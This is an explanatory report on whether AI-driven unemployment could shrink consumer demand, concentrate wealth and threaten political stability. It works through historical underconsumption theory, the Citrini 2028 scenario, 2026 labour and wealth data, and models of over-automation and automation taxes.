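# Wealth concentration, mass unemployment from AI and the risk to political stability

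## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace workers faster than those workers find other jobs. People have worried about it since the early nineteenth century, mostly on the workers' behalf. Some economists, investors and politicians now also argue that if artificial intelligence (AI) put most people out of work, the rich would lose too. Firms would lose the customers their profits depend on, and the political bargain that protects wealth would break down. No country has yet had mass unemployment from AI, so the argument rests on economic reasoning and on what happened in other times and places.

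### The chain of claims

The argument has five steps.

1. AI removes jobs faster than new ones appear.
2. Money that firms used to pay in wages goes to owners, meaning people who live mainly on profits, rents, interest and capital gains.
3. Total spending falls, because owners spend a smaller part of their income than workers do.
4. Firms sell less, and their owners lose profits and share values.
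5. People left without income stop accepting the rules that protect wealth.

Steps 1 to 4 make up an economic claim, that the rich lose their customers. Step 5 is a political claim, that the rich lose their security, and it depends only on the first two steps. Either claim can hold without the other. Owners might keep their profits by selling to one another, to governments and to foreigners, and still face an angry majority. Or sales might collapse in a country whose jobless citizens do not protest, because of apathy, fear or a decent welfare system. Paying people an income would address both problems, whereas a larger police force would address only the political one.

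The political claim relies on the idea of a social contract, meaning here a bargain in which people accept property and government in return for income, security and a say. The threat of revolt helps to maintain this bargain, because a ruling group that the majority could overthrow is under pressure to make concessions. Writers on the subject often speak loosely of "unrest" or "instability", which can mean riots, extremist voting, democratic erosion, coups or civil war. Research findings on inequality and conflict differ across these outcomes.

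Step 1 assumes more than it seems to. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the Substack writer aleximas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Someone invents nets that fish by themselves. The fishermen move to the coconut groves, fish become cheap, and the workers may end up better off than before. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The ten owners each want 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day although its machines could supply 10,000. The second invention does harm, unlike the first, because the workers have no other job to move to and because the owners already have all the food they want and see no point in investing. After working through the mathematics, aleximas concludes that an economy would probably not shrink in this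 way, though weak demand could slow its growth.

### The terms, and one household

National income divides into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year from one job, and the employer replaces that job with software that costs almost nothing. The $60,000 moves from the labour share to the capital share.

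The effect on spending depends on the marginal propensity to consume of workers and owners, which is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. A worked example by aleximas sets it at 0.90 for workers and 0.20 for owners. If $60,000 of income moves from a worker to owners, the worker's household cuts its spending by $54,000 and the owners raise theirs by $12,000. Aggregate demand, which is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners, falls by $42,000, unless the owners' extra savings of $48,000 fund new investment. If the worker finds another job at $30,000, income replacement (the share of lost pay that a new job or transfers make up) is 50%, and the household cuts its spending by $27,000 instead.

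The employer bears little of the loss in sales. If a hundred firms share it equally, the one that cut the job loses $420 in sales and saves $60,000 in wages, while the other 99 lose $41,580 between them. Their loss is a demand externality, meaning sales that other firms lose when one firm cuts wages or jobs.

With these numbers, firms as a group still gain, because they save more in wages than they lose in sales. But that depends on the software being almost free. If the employer rents it from a foreign supplier for $50,000 a year, the saving shrinks to $10,000 and the fall in spending grows to about $52,000. The employer still has a reason to cut the job, because its own share of the lost sales is only about $520. But firms as a group are worse off if more than about a fifth of the lost sales would have been profit. This is over-automation, meaning automation beyond the level that would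 give firms as a group the highest profit. Whether owners lose therefore depends on the size of these amounts, and the fact that workers are also customers isn't enough to settle it.

### Two centuries of the same worry

The economic half of the argument dates from the slump after the Napoleonic Wars. The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi, in 1819, and the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, in 1820, argued that a country could suffer a general glut, with more goods of every kind than people had the means to buy. Opponents such as David Ricardo relied on what economists now call Say's law, which holds that producing goods creates the income to buy other goods, so an unsold surplus of one thing points to a shortage of another. Sismondi mocked their lack of concern about displaced workers by imagining the king of England alone on his island, turning a crank while automata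 did all the country's work. Malthus thought the rich could supply the missing demand, because landlords and others who consumed without producing could spend freely.

Later in the century the English economist J. A. Hobson blamed the distribution of income. The rich received more than they cared to spend, saved the rest, and so paid for factories whose output the poor could not afford. The leading economists of Hobson's day dismissed this theory, known as underconsumption, but John Maynard Keynes treated Malthus and Hobson as forerunners in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes explained that an economy could stay depressed because firms produce only what they expect to sell, and nothing guarantees that investment will absorb what households save. The politics newsletter Unpopular Front applies this reasoning to AI. Wages are a cost to the firm that pays them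 and an income to the people who spend them, so a wage cut that helps one company can hurt all of them when they all make it at once. However, Keynes did not expect machines to cause permanent joblessness. His 1930 essay, which made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous, called the problem a temporary one of adjustment.

The best-known version of the argument is a joke in which Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around an automated car factory in the 1960s and asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, traced the story and found it half right. Reuther did claim to have had such an exchange, but in the early 1950s, and with someone he described only as a company official or one of the management people. The earliest trace is from a union conference on automation in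 November 1954. There is good evidence that Reuther told the story, but no sign of a second witness to the exchange, and Henry Ford II seems to be a later addition. O'Toole suggests that the Ford name stuck because the elder Henry Ford had promised a car cheap enough for any man on a good salary to own, and Reuther's reply turns that promise against the industry.

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, applied the idea to computing in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and *Rise of the Robots* (2015). *The Lights in the Tunnel* argues that an economy built on mass-market production must decline once automation has gone far enough, because the people who buy the products depend on jobs for their income. Earlier waves of machinery had moved workers from farms to factories and then to offices. Ford added the suspicion that software would also automate whatever work they moved to next.

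### The 2026 revival

The argument reached the stock market in February 2026 with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and its writers call it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

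The memo's argument rests on a feedback loop. Companies lay off office staff and spend part of the savings on AI, which improves and makes further layoffs possible. The people who lost their jobs spend less, so the companies that sold to them lose revenue and automate more to protect their margins. The memo argues that falling sales would not stop the spending on AI, because AI replaces a larger expense. A firm that paid $100 million for staff and $5 million for AI now pays $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but does not pass through households.

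Citrini Research also departs from the older story about whose spending matters, because the workers who lose out are well paid. In the memo, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. A product manager on $180,000 ends up driving for Uber at $45,000. The damage then spreads to public finances, with federal tax receipts 12% below forecast because the government mostly taxes pay, and to a $13 trillion mortgage market whose lenders assumed that borrowers would keep their salaries. Much of the harm to owners in this version comes through debt and falling asset prices, which the household example above leaves out.

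The political half of the memo is less detailed. Protesters from a movement called Occupy Silicon Valley block the entrances of two AI companies' offices for three weeks, while politicians argue over two proposals. One would pay displaced workers directly, partly from a tax on the computing that runs AI models. This resembles a token tax, which is a charge on the units of text or data that the models process. The other would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure and pay dividends to households. This resembles a public wealth fund, which is a state-owned portfolio of assets whose returns pay for public spending or dividends to citizens. The memo describes the blockade and a worsening public mood, but no coup, civil war or extremist government.

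The post that launched the essay drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, which questioned the essay's assumptions that companies can shed staff so fast and that Washington would respond so weakly. Share prices fell after the post. In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah calls for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a rebuttal in which the trading firm accused the writers of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

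A column on Senator Bernie Sanders's website makes the same case with less finance in it. The senator did not write it. Its author is Robert Reich, who was US labour secretary under President Clinton, and Reich (2026), in *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, wants to know where demand for AI products will come from once AI has thinned out the middle class. Reich first published the piece on Substack on 10 July 2026. Several executives have said that AI will shorten the working week. Reich replies that a four-day week will most likely come with four days' pay. The column lists ways to share the gains:

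- wealth taxes that pay for childcare, elder care and healthcare
- a national fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays every citizen a yearly dividend
- a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions, paid for by high taxes on the profits of the largest corporations

Reich looks partly to the heads of AI companies for the political will to do any of this, since they should realise how much they need a public with money to spend. The demand externality makes this difficult, because an executive may understand that the economy needs customers and still gain by cutting the next job when most of the lost sales fall on other firms. "The AI Layoff Trap", a paper by two economists, makes this its central point, and Unpopular Front reprints its abstract. The paper favours an automation tax, which is a charge on replacing a worker or a task with a machine,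 rather than a tax on profits.

### Jobs and AI capability at the end of 2026

Mass unemployment is a premise of the argument, but it is not happening now. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, though this makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it was. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce that month. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Over the year the labour force shrank by a million. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labour force, so the decline is weak evidence either way about AI's effect on employment.

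Direct counts of AI layoffs are small. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced cuts that companies attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it presumably includes some cuts that companies would have made anyway. Goldman also tries to model the net effect, and as of June it estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. On the other hand, the bank estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

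The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, recorded 38,579 that employers attributed to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. In November employers announced 75,321 cuts of all kinds (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 28% of them, or about 21,000, to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Earlier, mainly technology companies had given AI as a reason, but now makers of consumer products and insurers did too. Even so, total announced cuts for the first eleven months were 41% lower than a year before.

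None of this refutes the Citrini scenario, in which the unemployment rate does not jump in 2026 either and the recession begins by the second quarter of 2027. But the figures do not support the claim that the loop is already under way.

AI capability has advanced much faster than employment has changed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% in mid-2026 for Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that that model's successor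 had reached 41.3% by November, about twice the score of the next best model in the company's comparison.

The projects behind the 41.3% score are self-contained and come with a written brief, while most jobs also involve colleagues, clients and much work that nobody writes down, and many require physical presence. The score therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Even on these projects, the best agent still falls short of the professional more than half the time. But the Center for AI Safety found that the mid-2026 models did no worse on projects that had taken a human longer, so doing longer projects gives workers little protection.

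## How far could AI shift income and wealth to the owners of capital?

When income shifts from wages to profits, inequality in income, wealth and consumption can all increase, but they don't have to move together. Income is what people receive in a year, wealth is what they own minus what they owe, and consumption is the goods and services they use. A founder whose shares double in price becomes wealthier without receiving more pay or dividends, and may live exactly as before. If AI made legal advice and tutoring almost free, inequality in consumption could fall while inequality in wealth rose.

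### Who owns wealth and shares now

The richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). That is their highest share since the Federal Reserve's data began in 1989. The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%. The bottom half's share peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash, because mortgaged homes make up much of what these households own.

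Income is distributed more equally than wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

The pattern is the same worldwide. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of all wealth and receive more than half of all income. The poorest half own 2% of wealth and receive less than 10% of income. The share of wealth owned by the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, has grown from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6%.

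Ownership of company shares is more concentrated than wealth overall. The richest 1% of American households own 50.9% of shares and the bottom half own 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). These figures include mutual funds, and the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* cover stakes in both private and listed corporations. The next 9% of households held $21.4 trillion at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the total, according to the Federal Reserve, so the richest tenth own more than four-fifths.

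The wealth gap has also grown within the top 1%. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, calculates that households in the top 0.1% have an average net worth of about $204 million, which is 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1%, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. More than half of the top 0.1%'s assets are stocks and funds, which AI and technology companies have driven to record prices. But the economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that researchers can't tell from the data whether the top 0.1% own more AI stocks than the rest of the top 1%, because the Federal Reserve assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks.

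When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither company has a vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, so the people who direct an AI company can be different from those who collect most of its profits. Anyone with an index fund or a pension probably also owns a small part of Anthropic through shares in Amazon and Google, but how much they own depends on how much they have saved.

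### How easily machines can replace workers

Whether owners take a growing part of national income depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Above 1, capital and labour are substitutes, and owners can add machines without the return falling very fast. Below 1, they are complements, and new machines soon lack workers to operate them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them all, while the hands gain value.

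The standard formula, which treats the elasticity σ as constant, is:

capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Suppose the capital share is 0.40, so that the ratio on the left is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 1.5, the exponent is one third, the ratio grows 2.15 times to 1.44, and the capital share rises to 0.59. If the elasticity is 0.7, the exponent is −0.43, the ratio falls to 0.25, and the capital share drops to 0.20. The same formula gives the effect on output, pay and owners' income, for an unchanged number of workers:

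| Elasticity | New capital share | Output | Pay per worker | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 0.98 times |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 3.1 times | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |

If capital grows tenfold and the elasticity is 0.7, owners earn slightly less from their capital than before. With an elasticity of 1.5, owners gain far more than workers, but pay still doubles, so a falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. In this formula, extra capital never lowers pay, whatever the elasticity.

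Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor even for the past. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated it at about 1.25. Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, arrived at 0.3 after correcting published estimates for flawed methods and a bias towards striking results. The history of the capital share doesn't settle the question either, because Rognlie found that much of its measured rise came from housing and from firms' power to raise prices (Wossnig 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*).

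The calculation is also less reassuring for workers because it adds more capital of the same kind, whereas automation lets capital do things that only people could do before. Economists such as Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore treat production as a list of tasks, and automation as the transfer of tasks from workers to machines. In such a model, the capital share can rise even when the elasticity is below 1, and pay can fall if machines take over many tasks while making output only slightly cheaper. An elasticity estimated from decades when every machine needed an operator is also weak evidence about the effects of machines that don't need one.

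### What the models predict

Growiec and colleagues compare an economy in which AI remains a tool with one in which it can do everything. Output requires physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking. If AI always needs a human user, its share of income shrinks towards zero however fast it improves, because AI becomes plentiful while the people who use it remain scarce. Workers then receive all the income that doesn't go to physical capital. If AI can perform every essential task alone, the human share shrinks towards zero instead. Nearly all income goes to the owners of computers and robots, because firms can copy software almost instantly but have to build the machines that run it.

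Wossnig expects the lasting profits to go to the owners of leading AI models rather than the owners of robots. Anyone with money can build another robot, so competition pushes the return on robots down to a normal level. The owner of a leading AI model can charge for something that rivals can't reproduce, so that income lasts. Wossnig's simulation sets this income at about an eighth of output, rising to a quarter if it grows along with automation and approaching half in the most extreme version. These sizes are assumptions, so the simulation shows what would follow if such profits existed but isn't evidence that they will.

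Anthropic's contracts suggest that owners of AI companies and owners of data centres can both make money from AI. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Much of what customers pay for AI therefore goes to the owners of data centres. Google and Amazon also together own 28% of Anthropic.

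Where the owners live also matters. A country that buys its AI from abroad pays part of its income to foreigners every year, and they can use that money to buy the country's assets. In Wossnig's simulation of a country like the United Kingdom, foreigners end up owning about 70% of the capital stock, even though AI profit stays at an eighth of output. British statistics on income inequality might not show most of this shift, because the people who gain would live abroad.

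A higher capital share has only a limited effect on inequality if the distribution of capital ownership stays the same. Suppose the richest 1% receive 32.5% of capital income, in line with their share of US wealth, and 10% of all pay. When the capital share is 0.40, they get 19% of national income. At 0.59 they get 23%, and if all income went to capital they would get 32.5%. Their share could rise further only if wealth became more concentrated.

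*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains how automation could shift income and wealth to the owners of capital. In its model, automation permanently raises the return on wealth. In simpler models, people respond to a higher return by saving more, and the added capital brings the return back to its original level. Moll and colleagues assume that families sometimes lose or use up their fortunes, so saving never rises enough to do this. Families that keep their fortunes for a long time compound them at the higher rate, which widens the gap between the largest fortunes and the rest. Pay can stagnate because the gains that workers would have received from a larger capital stock go to owners.

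Small differences in growth rates compound into large gaps in wealth. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the fortunes of billionaires and centi-millionaires have grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the bottom half. At those rates, the largest fortunes would grow tenfold in 30 years, while wealth at the bottom would a little more than triple. Wossnig simulates a similar effect by letting some households earn persistently higher returns than others. Without redistribution, the top 1%'s share of wealth levels off at about 24%, less than the top 1% already hold in the United States.

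Trammell and Patel take the logic furthest. In Patel's summary, descendants of the "most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" end up "controlling all the galaxies". The argument starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, when capital lost value without workers. But once AI and robots can do the work, they argue, capital will no longer need workers, and nothing will stop the most patient savers from growing richer relative to everyone else.

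*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), one of several replies to the essay, addresses the essay's claims that the labour share will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The second claim does not follow from the first, because if everyone owned the same number of shares, everyone would have the same income even with a labour share of zero.

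In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi complains that people who argue about AI economics often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption, behind the forecast of endless wealth concentration, is that courts will enforce today's property rights for generations after human work has lost its value. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson sees a contradiction in expecting AI to dominate everything while property law stays the same, according to a summary on Slashdot. If Thompson is right, the forecast fails, but owners could lose the property rights that protect their wealth.

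Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) argue in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper, that AI could make wages more equal but wealth less equal. Earlier automation mostly hurt people on low and middle pay, but AI can also do the work of well-paid professionals, and displacing them would narrow the wage gap. These professionals also tend to own more shares and other assets, so higher returns on capital would make up for some of their lost wages. Firms have the strongest reason to adopt AI where wages are highest, which increases the gains to owners of capital.

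### What could spread the gains

Competition could pass much of the benefit of AI to users. Wossnig cites an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes, that the price of a token has fallen by a factor of roughly 200 a year. People who pay almost nothing for a service that used to cost hundreds of dollars can consume more on the same income. Cheap AI would do less to lower rents, land prices or the cost of medical care that still requires a person, and it would not help someone with no income. The low prices may also be temporary, as Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are charging little for now to grow quickly. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation also suggests that investors do not expect competition to eliminate its profits.

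Work that only people can do would also limit the shift, since scarce labour earns more as everything else becomes plentiful. According to Slashdot, Thompson points out that most farm jobs disappeared and people found other work that customers valued. But those workers moved to jobs that machines could not yet do, and full automation would leave no such jobs, except where customers insist on a person. A shortage of robots could give manual workers a temporary advantage because, as Growiec and colleagues put it, replacing human hands may take longer than replacing brains. Meanwhile, a plumber's pay could rise while an accountant's fell.

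Pensions spread ownership more widely than direct shareholding does. Federal Reserve data for early 2026 show that the top 1% held 11.8% of defined-contribution pensions, in which each saver has an investment account, and 6.6% of defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set income in retirement. Savers with an investment account gain when AI shares rise. A promised pension usually stays the same, and the employer or the taxpayer benefits from the better returns. Neither type helps much with mass unemployment, because people who lose their jobs stop contributing and may have to spend their savings early. A public wealth fund could reach people who have no pension.

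AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, which makes owners' income smaller than it looks. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that last four years, and earns $30 billion a year from them after paying for staff and electricity. It has to set aside $25 billion a year to replace the chips, so its owners can spend only $5 billion without running down the business. A capital share measured before depreciation counts the whole $30 billion. As short-lived chips make up more of the economy's capital, this measure will increasingly overstate what owners gain.

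Obsolescence can ruin individual owners as well. Zwick told Osmonbekov that some of today's biggest companies rose from obscurity while others that did well ten years ago are struggling, and he doubts that the split within the top 1% is permanent. Such turnover changes who is rich more than how much the rich own. A general fall in share prices would change both. Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Because the top 1% own half of all shares, a crash would quickly reduce wealth inequality, but it would not raise anyone else's income.

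## Can lost wages shrink the market that every firm sells to?

When income moves from workers to owners, total spending falls only if nobody else spends or invests the money that workers used to spend. Several economists have built models in which some of that money stays unspent and firms sell less. Their critics answer that everything a country produces earns someone an income, so the money cannot vanish. The critics are right that total income equals total production, but this is also true when a country produces less than it could, so it doesn't rule out a fall in sales.

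### Why firms would automate too much

Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University model the demand externality mathematically in "The AI Layoff Trap" (2026). The model is deliberately simple, according to a Boston University press release published on TMCnet, *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap" That Harms Both Workers* (2026).

In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. For each task, a firm can pay a worker a wage w or pay for AI at a cost c, so automating the task saves s = w − c. The displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost pay, which is the income replacement rate. Workers spend a share λ of their income on these firms' products. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by:

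ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

The firms divide the market equally, so the one that automates the task loses ℓ ÷ N and its rivals lose the rest. Automation also gets more expensive as it spreads through a firm. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs k × α, where k measures how quickly the cost rises.

A firm stops automating when the saving on the next task no longer exceeds the cost of fitting the AI plus the firm's own lost sales. If the firms decided together, they would count everyone's lost sales and stop earlier:

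- each firm's own choice: α = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k
- the choice that maximises joint profit: α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k
- the gap between them: ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) ÷ k

Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and AI costs 0.30, so automating the task saves 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30% of lost pay, so each automated task reduces total sales by 0.35. With seven firms, the one that automates bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05. If k is 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks. Joint profit would be highest at 35%, so over-automation is 30 percentage points.

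The table shows why firms don't stop at 35%. It gives one firm's change in profit compared with no automation, as a percentage of its original wage bill.

| | Other six firms automate 35% | Other six firms automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1% | −2.9% |
| This firm automates 65% | +10.6% | +1.6% |

The firm earns more by automating 65%, whatever the others do. All seven firms reason the same way, so each ends up with 1.6% instead of 6.1%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talking to one another would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking any unenforceable agreement.

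Owners still end up slightly better off than they would have been without AI. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that over-automation harms owners as well as workers because they compare it with a world in which firms automate less. Workers lose far more than owners. Their income, including what displaced workers recover, falls by 24.5% when firms automate 35% of tasks and by 45.5% when they automate 65%.

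Owners can lose from automation under other assumptions. If displaced workers recovered none of their pay, each automated task would remove 0.50 from sales, and owners would end up below the no-automation level by about 7% of the wage bill. With income replacement at 30%, owners also lose if AI costs more than 0.35, but they gain 10.6% if it costs only 0.10, despite the lost sales. In this model, owners do worst when AI is only somewhat cheaper than the workers it replaces and when displaced workers find no other income.

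Competition makes over-automation worse, because a firm with many rivals bears little of the loss it causes. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, each of two firms would automate 52.5%, and each of an unlimited number would automate 70%, so the first few competitors add most of the harm. If AI also produces more per task than a worker does, each firm has a further reason to automate, which is to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all the firms do it.

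### How far to trust the result

The conclusion depends on displaced workers earning less than before. If they moved into better-paid jobs, each automated task would add to sales, and firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. They add that AI may learn to do newly created jobs before displaced workers can move into them. The evidence from past job losses is weaker than it looks, because sales depend on what all workers earn, and total pay can rise even if the people who lost their jobs never regain their earlier earnings.

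The model also covers only one industry. TMCnet reports that the two economists consider this cautious, because in a larger economy layoffs in one industry would reduce sales in all the others. Lost wages would have that effect, but the savings from automation would spread too, because owners and the companies that supply the AI can spend or invest their extra profits in other industries. In one extension of the model, owners spend part of their profits on the firms' own products. If they spend a fifth, automation falls only from 65% to 64%, but this still leaves out what they do with the rest.

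Over-automation also depends on AI being difficult to install. If k were 0.35 or less in the example, full automation would maximise the firms' joint profit. Better AI could therefore eliminate over-automation by making installation easier, even though workers would lose more.

No one has yet observed this effect. The clearest sign of it would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect could be detected only if AI displaced far more workers than it has so far, and they describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis.

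### Why a tax works in the model and a basic income does not

An automation tax closes the gap if it equals the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals by automating a task, which is 0.30 in the example. Automating a task then saves the firm 0.40 instead of 0.70, and each firm stops at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the costs they impose on others.

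A universal basic income adds to every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so it does not change what a firm gains from automating the next task. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because it takes the same percentage of profit whatever the firm chooses. If automating one more task adds 0.30 to a firm's profit, a 30% tax leaves 0.21, so the firm still automates it. The table applies the model's formulas to the example.

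| Policy | Tasks that firms automate | Level that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| 30% tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms act together | 56% on average | 35% |
| Income replacement rises from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Automation tax of 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% |

Giving workers all the profits has little effect because workers spend only half their income with these firms, and much of that goes to rivals. An agreement among four firms raises their profits, but the three outsiders gain more by staying out, so each firm would prefer that the others sign.

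The basic income in this comparison goes equally to people with and without jobs. Wage insurance and severance pay do affect the result, because they go only to people who lose their jobs. They replace more of the lost wages, so each automated task reduces sales by less. Firms then automate slightly more, but the level of automation that maximises their joint profit rises much further, so the gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to 17. Retraining narrows the gap in the same way if it leads to better-paid work.

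Tsoukalas told TMCnet that "only a tax on automation itself actually changes the calculus". The abstract, as quoted by Unpopular Front, limits the result to a "transitioning economy" and concludes that an automation tax can remove the externality, without the word "only". The softer wording fits the results better, since raising income replacement to 100% would also close the gap.

Whether owners gain from the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. In the example, the tax raises 10.5% of the original wage bill. If the government returned all of this to firms, their profits would reach the joint maximum, 6.1% of the wage bill above the no-automation level. If it spent the money elsewhere, profits would be 4.4% of the wage bill below the no-automation level. If it paid the money to all workers, who spent half of it with these firms, profits would be 0.9% of the wage bill above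 that level, compared with 1.6% without the tax. So even owners who fully understood the trap might oppose the tax unless they received much of the revenue.

### Could output fall by half?

Alex Imas, who writes as aleximas, worked out how far total output could fall if income moved to people who spend little of it. In this model, firms produce only what customers buy. Households spend a baseline amount whatever their income, plus a part of each dollar they receive. Output is therefore:

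output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

In this example, the labour share before AI is 0.60, and workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar while owners spend 20, so the average marginal propensity to consume is 0.62. Baseline spending is 38, so output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05, which lowers the average marginal propensity to consume to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but baseline spending rises only to 40 because people already have enough of many things. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the economy could produce much more than before.

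The effect on output depends almost entirely on how people respond to lower prices. With baseline spending at 40, output shrinks once the labour share drops below 57%. If cheaper goods raised baseline spending to 57, the labour share could fall to 33% before output shrank. If baseline spending doubled, output would hardly fall even at a labour share of 5%.

In this version, owners' savings sit idle, which aleximas calls a strong assumption. In a second version, firms invest 15% of output before AI arrives. After the labour share collapses, they would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100. Lower interest rates might encourage some extra investment, but rates can fall only so far, and firms have little reason to build factories for customers who have no income. Output settles at about 37, because firms that sell less also invest less.

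Aleximas gives four reasons to doubt that this would happen. The labour share would probably fall more slowly and less far, because some work needs a physical presence, personal trust or a decision that the law requires a human to make. People keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and AI might offer the rich longer lives or personalised companions. The chance to sell these products would give firms a reason to invest. And governments would probably respond with social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public wealth fund before output began to shrink.

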